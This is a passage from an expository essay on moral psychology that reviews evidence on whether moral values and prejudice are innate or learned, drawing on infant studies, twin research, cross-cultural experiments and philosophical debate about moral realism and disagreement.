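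The calculation depends on the examples being a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If parents react only to what they catch their children doing, and small children can seldom prevent an accident, then the absence of rebukes for letting things happen is weak evidence about the rule. So the strength of the size principle as a reply to the nativists depends partly on what parents say at home, and Heyes finds that kind of evidence missing.

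In experiments, people do generalise narrowly. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants who saw only examples of someone causing a bad outcome extended the rule to other ways of causing it, but not to failing to prevent it. They learned the broader rule only when the examples included failures to prevent the outcome, but they inferred the narrow rule from a single example of someone causing it. In the case of the toys, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so people seem to expect narrow rules before they see much evidence.

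Nativists can say that this expectation is innate. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn it too, because most of the rules they have met apply to actions. In one of their studies, participants learned either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those who had learned rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule was also against allowing one. In another study, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. The studies show that experience can shift the expectation, but an innate expectation might shift as well, so they don't show that experience created it.

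### Who a rule applies to

Learners also have to work out who a rule applies to. Many psychologists think people have a built-in tendency to assume that rules apply only to members of a group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether the size principle could explain such narrow rules instead.

Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, some "Hibbles" and the rest "Glerks". About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, each labelled "against the rule". Participants said whether other islanders, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group, were breaking the rule. The researchers varied what share of the population belonged to the violators' group.

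If that group makes up a fifth of the island's population, it would be a striking coincidence for all four violations to come from it under a rule that applied to everybody. The odds favour a rule for that group alone by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If the group makes up four fifths of the population, the odds are only about 2.4 to 1.

| Violators' group as share of the island | Chance of a rule for everyone, for a learner with no prior preference | Adult judgements that applied the rule to the other group |
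|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers shifted as the size principle predicts. The researchers also tested 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds limited the rule to the violators' group in 33 per cent of scorable trials when the violators came from the 20 per cent group, and in 18 per cent when they came from the 80 per cent group. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both cases.

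Both adults and children were more inclusive than the formula predicts, and Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out favouring rules that apply to everyone. But no single starting preference fits the adults' answers. Matching them would require initial odds for a universal rule of about 240 to 1 in the first row of the table, 10 to 1 in the second and 2 to 1 in the third. People seem to respond to the proportions much more weakly than the formula predicts, or some of them were guessing.

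The experiment shows that people can arrive at a rule for one group without any bias in favour of their own, but it can't show that they usually do so this way. The participants were neither Hibbles nor Glerks, and had nothing to gain from a rule about ribbons. Partington and colleagues accept that group loyalty may affect how people learn real norms, which evidence adults look for, and which evidence children encounter.

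Even a perfect account of how people infer rules wouldn't explain why they care about them. A tourist can work out the dress code of a temple without minding if someone breaks it. Prinz would say that the tourist lacks the right feelings. May reports that Nichols disagrees and doesn't think natural emotions can explain moral motivation. In *Rational Rules*, his book on moral learning, Nichols argues that mentally representing something as a rule gives people some motivation to follow it.

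### An innate system for acquiring local norms

In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed an intermediate view. They think people have innate machinery for acquiring norms but get the norms themselves from the surrounding community. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) summarises their view.

The machinery has two parts. The first infers rules from signs that people nearby punish certain kinds of behaviour, and passes them to the second. It works automatically and a child can't choose to switch it off, although it may shut down gradually from late adolescence. The second part stores the rules, recognises violations, and produces a desire to obey the rules and to punish people who don't. The rules can concern harm, sex, food or burial, and can apply to everyone or only to unmarried men or members of one caste.

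Prinz compares a trait of this kind to the starling's ability to copy the songs of other birds. The starling has no fixed song, but it is born with a system for learning songs. Whether a similar system in humans counts as moral nativism depends on whether a rule about burial is a moral rule. Either way, particular moral values would be learned.

Kelly and Stich argue for innate machinery on the grounds that every known society has norms, that normal children know some by the age of three to five, and that children usually adopt the norms of the group they grow up in, whatever their ancestry. The last fact is good evidence that the content of norms is learned. The case for innate machinery is weaker, because every society punishes people for something, so a child with ordinary learning abilities and a wish to avoid trouble would also pick up norms early. Such a child might not obey when nobody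 was watching, but Heyes's account of how habits outlast their rewards could explain at least some unobserved obedience.

Researchers who work on aligning AI systems with human intentions also debate how a learning system comes to have values. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the genome can't directly specify values about things the brain has to learn about. A woman who fears her friend's death has built her concept of death from experience, and the connections that encode it differ from one brain to another, so her genes can't locate that concept and attach a fear to it. They can build a detector for sugar on the tongue, and she can then learn to value whatever leads to sugar. Steven Byrnes similarly holds that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hardwired drives, while the cortex learns from scratch. He counts some social drives as hardwired, and has worked on how they come to respond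 to a thought about somebody else's feelings. Turner's argument makes an innate rule against theft unlikely if children have to learn what property is, but it allows for an innate response to a simpler signal, such as a scream.

### What evidence can change

Whether a learned value is easier to correct than an innate one depends on how the person learned it. Carl, who gives newcomers' welfare a tenth of its full weight, might have grown up with parents who stiffened whenever he played with foreign children and relaxed when he came home. He would have learned to be indifferent to outsiders without forming any beliefs about them, so better information about the harm newcomers do would not change that indifference.

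Carl might instead have inferred a rule. If he had often heard adults condemn people for cheating neighbours but never for cheating foreigners, the size principle would lead him to conclude that the rule protects only neighbours. This conclusion is a belief, and Nichols thinks that different evidence can move people towards more inclusive moralities. But the evidence would have to be about what the rule covers, as when Carl hears people he respects condemn someone for cheating foreigners. Facts about the foreigners themselves wouldn't be relevant. May also observes that what a society treats as a violation isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics.

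If Sripada and Stich are right, a stored norm is even harder to correct with facts. Kelly and Stich say that the motivation to comply doesn't depend on what a person believes about the consequences of complying. A man who has absorbed a norm against eating with outsiders could accept that doing so would cause no harm and still feel that he mustn't.

People do revise learned values in other ways. *Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule is different from understanding its purpose. Someone who asks what purpose letting people vote serves will struggle to find one that applies only to men, and may then extend the rule to women. May's example is the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people across age groups and religious denominations. Many people discovered that a daughter or a friend they already loved was gay, and found it hard to keep rejecting others for being gay. May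 attributes the change largely to a wish to be consistent. But a parent in that position also learns something about what gay people are like, so the example can't separate a change of values from the correction of a false belief.

Prinz (2006), in *The emotional basis of moral judgments*, argues that the bad is whatever causes disapproval in a community of moralisers. On this view, correction has a further limit. If everyone in Carl's town disapproved of admitting newcomers, and still disapproved after learning all the facts, they would not be mistaken about any further moral fact.

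## What infants, twins and different cultures show

If basic values are innate, some sign of them should appear in every society, before children have had much time to learn. If people learn their values, children should start out much alike everywhere and grow to resemble the adults around them. Psychologists have looked for both patterns in babies too young to talk and in societies with very different ways of life.

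### Helpers and hinderers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, reports the best-known evidence for moral judgement in babies. A baby watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes a second shape, the helper, pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third, the hinderer, pushed it back down. Once the baby lost interest, an experimenter offered it the helper and the hinderer. All twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering. Hamlin and her colleagues argued that such an early ability is probably a biological adaptation and may be a foundation for moral thought.

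Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2012, in an exchange that Hamlin describes in *An Eye on Animacy and Intention*. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies enjoy bouncing, so they may have reached for the helper because it appeared just before something fun. When Scarf and colleagues made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in their version didn't point up the hill, so the babies couldn't tell what it was trying to do.

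ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly repeat well-known infant studies, later ran a much larger version of the hill experiment as its fourth project. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues describe it in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, which the journal corrected in 2025. They tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in 37 laboratories on five continents, and could use the data from 567. Of the babies who saw the climber, 49 per cent chose the helper. Other babies saw the same pushes applied to an object with no face, and 56 per cent of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

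In the original study, 26 of 28 babies (93 per cent) chose the helper. Even if only half of the 567 babies saw the climber, chance would rarely move the result by more than about six points, so the true figure for the new version is unlikely to be much above 55 per cent. This lower figure removes most of the support that the hill experiment gave to moral nativism.

Lucca and colleagues conclude only that babies' preference for helpers is weaker than people thought, or absent, or develops later. The babies in their study watched a video, whereas those in the original had watched a live show. Researchers have also used other scenes, such as a puppet struggling to open a box, and when Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian pooled the available studies in 2018, they found that about two infants in three chose the kinder character. Even if babies lack the preference in their first year, nativism could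 still be true, because teeth and beards also develop after birth without any teaching.

For the same reason, even a successful replication would not have proved that babies are born preferring those who help. By six months, people have fed, lifted and comforted a baby many times, and she could have learned from this to like anyone who helps. Studies of how babies respond to unfamiliar people suggest that much less time can be enough.

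### Faces and voices

Newborns look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's. If they also favoured people of their own race, that would be some evidence that people innately sort each other by race. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Three-month-olds, but not newborns, prefer own-race faces*, using white babies born at a hospital in Sheffield. They showed 64 newborns, on average under three days old, pairs of photographs matched for sex and attractiveness, and filmed the babies' eyes. They then did the same with 64 three-month-olds, whose mothers said the babies had had little or no contact with people of other races.

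| White face shown next to | Newborns' looking time on the white face | Three-month-olds' looking time on the white face |
|---|---|---|
| an African face | 51% | 60% |
| a Middle Eastern face | 50% | 58% |
| an Asian face | 48% | 58% |

The study tested only sixteen babies for each pairing, so it could have missed a slight preference among the newborns. But the newborns could probably see the differences between the groups, because newborns can tell one white face from another. Brightness doesn't explain the older babies' preference, because the Asian and white photographs were almost equally bright.

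In *Nature and Nurture in Own-Race Face Processing*, Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues separated the effect of a baby's own race from the effect of the race of the people around it. White babies in a mostly white environment looked longer at white faces, and African babies in Africa looked longer at African ones. Babies of Ethiopian parents who were growing up in Israel looked equally at both. *Cross-Race Preferences for Same-Race Faces Extend Beyond the African Versus Caucasian Contrast* (2007) found that Chinese babies who had seen only Chinese faces also preferred faces of their own group. Babies look longer at women's faces if their main carer is a woman, but may not if their main carer is a man. These findings fit a general liking for familiar kinds of face, which doesn't require any built-in idea of race.

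Looking at a face is also different from liking the person. *Modeling Infant i's Look on Trial t* reports a study that followed babies as they grew and found no overall own-race preference at three months. At that age, babies who took short looks leaned towards own-race faces, and those who took long looks leaned towards other-race faces. At six and nine months, the babies as a group looked longer at other-race faces. If looking time measured affection, these babies would have grown fonder of people of other races during their first year. A better guess is that babies look at whatever is easiest or most interesting for them to process at the time.

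Their skill at telling faces apart changes over the same period. In *The Other-Race Effect Develops During Infancy*, white three-month-olds could recognise faces from all four groups tested. Six-month-olds could recognise only white and Chinese faces, and nine-month-olds only white ones. Experience narrows the range of faces babies can tell apart, much as it narrows the range of speech sounds they can distinguish. The narrowing is easy to counteract at first. Kelly and colleagues mention an experiment in which three-month-olds failed to recognise a face of another race after seeing one example, but succeeded after seeing three.

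How babies act toward people is better evidence of social preference than where they look. Kinzler and Spelke (2011) let white ten-month-olds take a toy from either a white or a Black adult, and the babies took toys from both equally often. Two-and-a-half-year-olds gave presents to both equally. Only five-year-olds said they would rather be friends with children of their own race. By that age, children have had years to notice who lives near whom and who visits whose house.

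Language affects children much earlier. Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke (2007), in *The native language of social cognition*, showed 24 six-month-olds from English-speaking families in the Boston area films of two women, one speaking English and the other Spanish. The women were bilingual and swapped languages for half the babies, so their faces couldn't explain the result. When the women later appeared side by side, smiling and silent, the babies spent 61 per cent of their time looking at the one who had spoken English. In a similar test with ten-month-olds, two women on a screen silently held out identical toys, and real toys then appeared on the table. Babies in Boston more often took the one from the English speaker, and babies in Paris the one from the French speaker.

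Accent was enough to produce a preference among eight five-year-olds in Boston, who nearly always chose a child with an American accent as a friend over one with a French accent, although children their age could understand both. The evidence from babies is weaker. They looked at the woman with the native accent 56.5 per cent of the time, which is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction.

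Babies in Paris favour French speakers before they can speak themselves. They must have learned which speakers to favour, so an early preference can have entirely learned content. Kinzler and colleagues think that the general tendency to favour one's own language group begins to emerge well before children know anything about conflicts between groups. *“Native” Objects and Collaborators* (Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke, 2012) describes a later experiment in which a native and a foreign speaker introduced two different toys, and ten-month-olds preferred the native speaker's. This choice may not show loyalty to the speaker, and Kinzler and colleagues suggest that babies may be selecting suitable teachers. Copying a local person would help a baby learn local habits, even if she has nothing against foreigners.

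### Race as a sign of alliance

Adults do sort people by race, quickly and without meaning to. By the 1990s, psychologists had searched for two decades without finding a situation in which adults didn't. Many concluded that the mind automatically records a stranger's race along with their sex and age. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, thought this unlikely on evolutionary grounds. They argued that our ancestors travelled on foot and rarely moved house by more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone from a population different enough to count as another race. Natural selection therefore couldn't have built a mechanism for noticing race.

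Early humans did encounter rival bands, and shifting alliances within their own. Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the mind has a mechanism for tracking alliances, which uses any noticeable feature that helps to predict them, such as dress, dialect or skin colour. In a segregated society, race is one of those features. If they are right, people should pay less attention to race when it stops predicting alliances.

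They tested this using people's memory errors. Participants saw photographs of eight young men, each paired with sentences from a quarrel between two basketball teams, then tried to match each sentence to the man who had said it. Someone who has mentally sorted the men by team will confuse teammates with each other more often than with opponents. Each man had three teammates and four opponents, so random guesses would fall on opponents more often, and the researchers corrected for this. Each team had two Black and two white players, so race did not indicate which team a man was on.

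In the first experiment, all the men wore the same clothes, and participants could identify the teams only from remarks, such as one accusing the other side of starting the fight. In the second, one team wore grey shirts and the other wore yellow. The figures below measure how strongly participants sorted the men, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Sorting by race | Sorting by team |
|---|---|---|
| Teams identifiable only from speech (55 participants) | 0.67 | 0.31 |
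| Teams also marked by shirt colour (52 participants) | 0.49 | 0.79 |

Watching the quarrel for less than four minutes was enough to make team matter more than race. This became one of the most cited findings in evolutionary psychology, but the design has a serious flaw that, according to Pietraszewski (2021) in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, went unnoticed in more than a thousand citations. Race did not predict sides in either experiment, and only the shirts changed between them, so the shirts may have caused the drop from 0.67 to 0.49 by drawing attention away from faces. Kurzban and colleagues had tried to rule that out by repeating the experiments with mixed-sex teams, and sorting by sex fell less than sorting by race. Pietraszewski considers that difference suggestive but inconclusive. He also has doubts about the original figures because he thinks the method of correcting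 for guesses was faulty.

He then ran the comparison the earlier study lacked. Some participants saw the same faces in the same coloured shirts but heard nothing suggesting there were two teams. They sorted the men by race at a strength of 0.75 and took almost no notice of the shirts. When the shirts marked rival teams, sorting by race fell to 0.49 for basketball and 0.53 for football. Sorting by sex started at 0.80 and fell by less in every version. The shirts were the same throughout, so they can't explain the drop, and the alliance hypothesis is now better supported than it was in 2001.

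The effect doesn't require conflict. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) found that peaceful cooperation across racial lines also made people sort others less by race, and sometimes stop altogether, without changing how they sorted by sex. All of these experiments measure how people classify strangers, not how hostile they are towards them, and someone can notice another person's race without disliking them for it.

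### Comparing twins

Experiments like these look for what people have in common. Twin studies start from how they differ. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike in some attitude than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the gap to genes, and they double it because fraternal twins already share half:

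heritability = 2 × (similarity of identical twins − similarity of fraternal twins)

Suppose identical twins' scores on a questionnaire about an attitude correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.3. The estimated heritability is 0.4. Another 0.1 of the variation is associated with the twins' shared home and upbringing, and the remaining 0.5 with their separate experiences and measurement error. The heritability estimate is too high if identical twins have more similar experiences than fraternal twins do in ways that affect the attitude. When parents resemble each other in the attitude, as couples often do in politics, fraternal twins are genetically more alike than the calculation assumes, which makes the estimate too low.

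Heritability estimates for moral foundations, the innate systems that Haidt and Joseph proposed, vary widely. Kevin Smith and colleagues, in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), found little evidence that people's scores were heritable. But in *Testing heritability of moral foundations* (2023), Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates studied two samples totalling 2,020 people and put heritability at 49 per cent for concern with care and fairness, and 66 per cent for concern with loyalty, authority and purity. Part of the difference probably arises because Zakharin and Bates estimated what several questionnaire scales have in common, which removes much of the measurement error.

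Heritability doesn't measure innateness, so neither the low figures from Smith and colleagues nor the high figures from Zakharin and Bates show whether moral foundations are innate. Smith and colleagues treated their result as a problem for the theory because they thought innate foundations must be at least partly heritable.

Attitudes to groups are also somewhat heritable. Social dominance orientation measures how far a person wants some groups to rank above others. Thomas Kleppestø and colleagues (2019) studied 1,987 Norwegian twins and estimated a heritability of 37 per cent for wanting some groups to dominate others and 24 per cent for opposing equality between groups. They found that the genetic influences on these scores overlapped considerably with those on political attitudes about how to share power and resources. Byron D'Andra Orey and Hyung Park (2012) studied twins from Minnesota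 and estimated a heritability of about 18 per cent for ethnocentrism, the tendency to rate one's own group above others.

We can't tell from these figures whether the content of a prejudice is innate. Imagine two valleys in which some people are more fearful than others, partly for genetic reasons. Adults in the first valley tell frightening stories about the fishermen on the coast, and adults in the second tell them about the shepherds in the hills. The most fearful people in each valley become the most hostile, so identical twins are more alike in their hostility than fraternal twins. A researcher in the first valley would correctly report that hatred of fishermen is heritable. But if families in the two valleys exchanged babies at birth, the fearful children born in the first would grow up hating shepherds.

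Gary Lewis and Timothy Bates (2010) looked for something like this pattern in American twins who had answered questions about how much they favoured their own religious, ethnic and racial groups. The model that best fitted the answers combined a general genetic tendency to side with one's own group with further genetic influences specific to each kind of group. Models with only the general tendency or only the specific influences fitted poorly. In the valleys, the general tendency would correspond to fearfulness. The specific influences are harder to interpret, because a gene that affects how religious people are would also affect how much they favour fellow believers, without having anything to do with outsiders.

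### Comparing societies

Societies can differ even where genes don't, so comparing them is a better way to look for learned values. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked first at what societies agree on. They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of the owner.

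Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies in *Moral universals*, using a computer to count words associated with each of the seven. They found all seven in every region of the world. Counting words is cruder than reading, since a passage can mention bravery without showing whether the people in it admire it. Still, the two studies together make it hard to believe that societies choose their values at random.

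These findings don't show where the agreement comes from, because the learning view predicts it too. The agreement also doesn't extend to outsiders. A village could honour all seven while raiding its neighbours, and the raids would require bravery and loyalty to the group.

Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) found more variation when they asked people directly. They told stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale. In the stories, someone stole, hit another person, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, on purpose or by accident. People in every society took intentions into account to some degree, but the degree varied widely. Hadza foragers in Tanzania and Himba herders in Namibia, for example, thought poisoning the water was about equally bad whether or not it was deliberate.

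This fits poorly with the idea of a universal moral grammar, in which working out what someone intended is one of the first steps towards any verdict. Defenders could say that people in all ten societies take that step and that culture only sets how much weight it gets. That is a reasonable reply, but anyone who makes it accepts a good deal of the learning view. If the weight given to intentions can range from very great to almost none, depending on where a person grew up and the kind of harm, then much of what matters in a moral judgement is learned.

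To study when that learning happens, Bailey House and colleagues (2013) ran a sharing game with 326 children aged three to fourteen and 120 adults, in six societies that included foragers, herders and city dwellers. In one version, a child could take two treats and leave another child with none, or take one so that each got one. In the other, the child got one treat either way and chose only whether the other child got one too.

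When children could be generous without giving anything up, they became more generous with age in all six societies, and the societies differed little. When sharing meant giving up a treat, it declined in all six until middle childhood, after which the societies diverged as children moved towards the behaviour of adults in their own community. The younger children lived in the same cultures, so the late divergence suggests that this kind of sharing depends on local norms that children begin to take seriously only at around that age. This pattern fits Sripada and Stich's proposal that people have innate mechanisms for acquiring norms, although improvements in children's general understanding of other people might also produce it.

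### Readiness and target

This evidence fits a mixed view better than the view that moral values are wholly innate or wholly learned. People probably share general dispositions, including some concern for others, an ability to read intentions, and a readiness to notice who belongs with whom. Experience then determines how much weight each disposition gets and whom it applies to. This view is close to Haidt and Joseph's weak nativism and compatible with Prinz's view that none of the dispositions evolved for making moral judgements. The evidence gives little support to detailed innate moral rules, and even less to an innate tendency to divide humanity into races.

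For prejudice, the important distinction is between a readiness to divide people into groups and the choice of which groups to dislike. The readiness appears with very little prompting. As Kurzban and colleagues note, people favour their own side even when an experimenter has put them into temporary, anonymous groups on a trivial basis, and favouritism towards one's own group seems to exist in every culture. Such experiments don't prove that the readiness is innate, because the participants have usually grown up with teams, schools and nations, and may have learned that people are supposed to back their own side. The preference for native speakers begins too early for that explanation, but it may just be a liking for what is familiar.

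There is much better evidence that people learn whom to treat as outsiders. Babies in Paris favour French speakers, while babies in Boston favour English speakers, and babies who see faces of two races every day look at both equally. Carl, who gives newcomers a tenth of the normal weight, may have been born ready to care more about his own side, but he had to learn that the newcomers weren't on it. On the alliance hypothesis, he could have learned this by seeing who worked, ate and quarrelled with whom, without forming a belief about what newcomers are like.

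Kurzban and colleagues concluded hopefully that racism may last only as long as social alliances keep reinforcing it. Their experiments support the link between race and alliances better than they support this optimism. When participants began to pay less attention to skin colour, they sorted the same eight men by shirt colour instead, and more strongly than they had sorted them by race.

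## Whether moral disagreement survives agreement on the facts

People in different societies can reach opposite verdicts from the same principle. The psychologists Karl Duncker (1939) and Solomon Asch (1952) thought this happened often. In one of Asch's cases, the members of a society kill their parents before old age weakens them. They do this for their parents' good, though an outsider might think they don't care about them. They believe that the dead live forever in another world in the condition they were in when they died, so they think a son who lets his mother grow frail condemns her to an eternity of frailty.

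Duncker argued that people judge an act by what they take it to mean in its circumstances. He discussed the medieval ban on charging interest, which Europeans later dropped. As he saw it, medieval borrowers were mostly people in need, and a lender who charged them interest was profiting from their distress. Later borrowers were mostly businessmen who would use the loan to make money, so it seemed fair for the lender to take a share. Someone could condemn the first lender and approve of the second without changing principles. The son in Asch's case is presumably wrong about the afterlife, but here nobody has to be mistaken about the facts, because lending itself had changed.

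These cases show that opposite customs can rest on shared values, but not how often they do. The custom may also have come before the belief about the afterlife, since people who struggle to feed the old would find it convenient to think that an early death does the old good.

### What moral realists have at stake

If the outsider convinced the son that there is no afterlife and the son then spared his mother, their disagreement was not fundamental. Philosophers care whether any moral disagreements are fundamental mainly because of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks about them. Hassan writes in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that many philosophers on both sides accept that realism is false if rational, open-minded and fully informed people would still disagree about morality. One such dispute wouldn't be enough, since realism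 could still be true if people never agreed on whether to give 20 or 30 per cent of their salary to charity.

Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, thinks the real threat from moral disagreement is to moral knowledge. A realist who believes that slavery is wrong has to accept that entire societies got this wrong. Unless she can explain what distorted their thinking but not hers, she may be right only by luck.

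Realists can explain moral disagreement by pointing out that people favour their own interests, are biased, and seldom think systematically about ethics. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch is struck by how easy such explanations are to find. The most popular is ignorance of non-moral facts. Richard Boyd claimed in 1988 that agreement on those facts would eliminate almost all disagreement about ordinary moral issues. Ralph Wedgwood applies the idea to Aristotle's defence of some forms of slavery, which he attributes to Aristotle's belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was in their own interest.

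### The Hopi and their birds

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to find out whether such explanations always work. Anthropologists' reports seldom revealed how much of a moral difference came from different beliefs about religion or the natural world, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published the results in 1954. Doris and Stich (2005) describe one of his cases in *As a Matter of Fact*. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One informant told Brandt, "Nobody objects to this."

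Brandt expected white Americans to object, and he looked for a belief that could explain the difference. If the Hopi had thought that birds feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded in the afterlife for suffering, the case would have been like Asch's. They believed neither, and even seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude, though he warned that fieldwork rarely allows much confidence. If he was right, the Hopi were like Carl in the town of newcomers, because they knew about the harm to the bird and gave it little weight.

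Brandt searched more carefully than most, but he could rule out only the beliefs he thought of. According to Stich, Rose and Machery in *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy*, he also compared what the Hopi told him with what he assumed white Americans would say. Many white Americans of the time hunted for sport, so the two groups may have disagreed less than he thought.

Peng and colleagues later took the same approach in an unpublished experiment. They asked Chinese and American participants about a case in which the only way to prevent a deadly riot is to frame an innocent man. The two groups judged the case differently. The researchers looked for a factual disagreement that might explain why but, like Brandt, found none.

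### Insults in the American South

The best-known evidence for fundamental disagreement comes from comparing the American South with the North. Some kinds of violence are more common in the South, and in 1996 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attributed this to a culture of honour, in which a man who doesn't answer an insult looks weak enough to bully. Such cultures tend to develop among herders, because livestock is easier to steal than land. In remote country the owner can't count on the state to stop thieves, so it helps to be known for hitting back. Many white settlers of the South came from herding regions of Britain, and Nisbett and Cohen argued that the settlers' culture of honour has persisted after the herding ended.

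White southern men are much more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that start with an argument, but no more likely to be involved in killings during a robbery or other felony. In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to affronts, and to say that someone who failed to respond violently was "not much of a man".

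Nisbett and Cohen also sent hundreds of employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with one criminal conviction. In some letters, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, laughed at him and challenged him to step outside. In others, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from the South were significantly more cooperative and sympathetic towards the killer. One southern employer wrote that almost anyone could have ended up in his situation, and invited him to drop in. The replies to the car thief didn't differ by region.

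In a laboratory study, white male students from the South and the North at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples, supposedly to measure their blood sugar. As each student walked down a corridor, a man working for the researchers bumped into him and swore at him. Cortisol, a stress hormone, and testosterone then rose sharply in the southerners and much less in the northerners.

Doris and Stich argue that this disagreement might well persist under ideal conditions, and Doris defended the same view with Alexandra Plakias in 2008. Southerners don't seem to be making an exception for themselves, since the employers were excusing a stranger from Michigan. Nothing suggests that southerners reason worse than northerners. Both groups would presumably agree that the man in the bar delivered an insult, so Doris and Stich find it hard to imagine which other fact could lead them to agree. Even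 if southerners learned that their code leads to more deaths, they might reply that honour is worth those deaths.

But the two groups might also have a factual disagreement about what happens to a man who lets an insult pass. Someone who expects bullies to target him afterwards, with no help from the sheriff, has a reason to fight that other people lack. Nisbett and Cohen's own account of how honour cultures begin depends on this danger. If southerners still believe in the danger although the police now protect them, part of the moral disagreement rests on an outdated belief. Neither the employers' letters nor the saliva samples can show whether southerners still believe in it.

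In *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, Demetriou (2014) says he thinks honour is a system of rules for competing for prestige rather than a way to deter attackers. If he is right, correcting people's beliefs about the danger of attack would change little, and honour cultures differ from liberal ones more deeply than Nisbett and Cohen suggest. Demetriou still doesn't conclude that moral realism is false. He finds the principles of honour plausible in some contexts and suggests that there may be more than one sound set of values.

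### Whether two groups judge the same act

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's idea against Brandt. Two groups disagree fundamentally only if they are judging the same act, and what the act is depends partly on what they take it to mean. A Hopi parent might see a child playing with a pet where Brandt saw a child tormenting an animal. Ruling out a few beliefs about pain and the afterlife doesn't establish that both saw the same act. Moody-Adams also doubted that a culture has a single moral outlook for an outsider to discover, so the informant who said that nobody objected may not have spoken for the whole group.

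Smyth replies that critics of realism don't need to compare whole cultures, because disagreement between individuals would work just as well. The point about meaning is harder to answer. It is a good reason to ask people more about how they understand an act. But the claim that people share values becomes impossible to test if, whenever they reach opposite verdicts, they are assumed to have understood the act differently.

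Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) also doubted that the honour studies could settle the question. They suggested testing whether all peoples recognise the same moral distinctions, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. Hauser's earlier participants had drawn that distinction. But when he and Linda Abarbanell put similar dilemmas to Tseltal-speaking Maya in a rural part of Chiapas, Mexico, the villagers did not judge causing harm to be worse than allowing it by, for example, failing to warn the victim. They otherwise answered versions of the trolley problem much as internet users in industrial societies did. Fraser and Hauser thought this difference was a more promising candidate for fundamental disagreement.

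Such stories leave less room than fieldwork for hidden disagreement about the facts, because they specify who does what and what happens as a result. Readers can still fill in details, though. Villagers who depend on each other every day might assume that a neighbour who gives no warning wants the victim to be harmed. The finding itself may not hold up. Stich and colleagues report that a very large unpublished study by Kneer and colleagues found little variation between cultures in how much the distinction matters.

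People can judge the same story very differently because they disagree about the facts. In one study, 83 per cent of Tibetan Buddhist monks and 64 per cent of lay Tibetans thought it permissible to push a large man off a footbridge to save five people from a trolley, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of American laypeople. Tibetan Buddhism teaches that people are reborn, so the monks and the Americans may disagree about what death does to the man, much as Asch's son and the outsider did. The Himba herders who judged deliberate and accidental poisoning about equally bad might likewise believe that nobody can be sure what another person intended. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture, questions whether the Himba study shows anything about moral judgement.

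Mark Alfano concludes that most moral disagreements between cultures come from ignorance of the facts or from different weightings of shared values, according to Syndicate's *Moral Psychology*, a discussion of his book. This conclusion supports the critics of realism more than it may seem to, because differences in weighting can be fundamental. Ann and Carl, for example, still disagreed after learning the same facts because they weighted the newcomers' welfare differently.

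### How much moral error ignorance explains

Smyth thinks that realists rely far too heavily on ignorance to explain moral disagreement. One reason is that many apparently factual beliefs contain a moral judgement. People who disagree about abortion often disagree about whether a fetus is a person, but for most of them "person" already means something that deserves protection. Smyth argues that "human" works the same way. Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He was addressing Jews directly, so he can't have thought they lacked the intelligence to understand him. He was condemning them for denying that Jesus was the Son of God, and he was right that they denied it.

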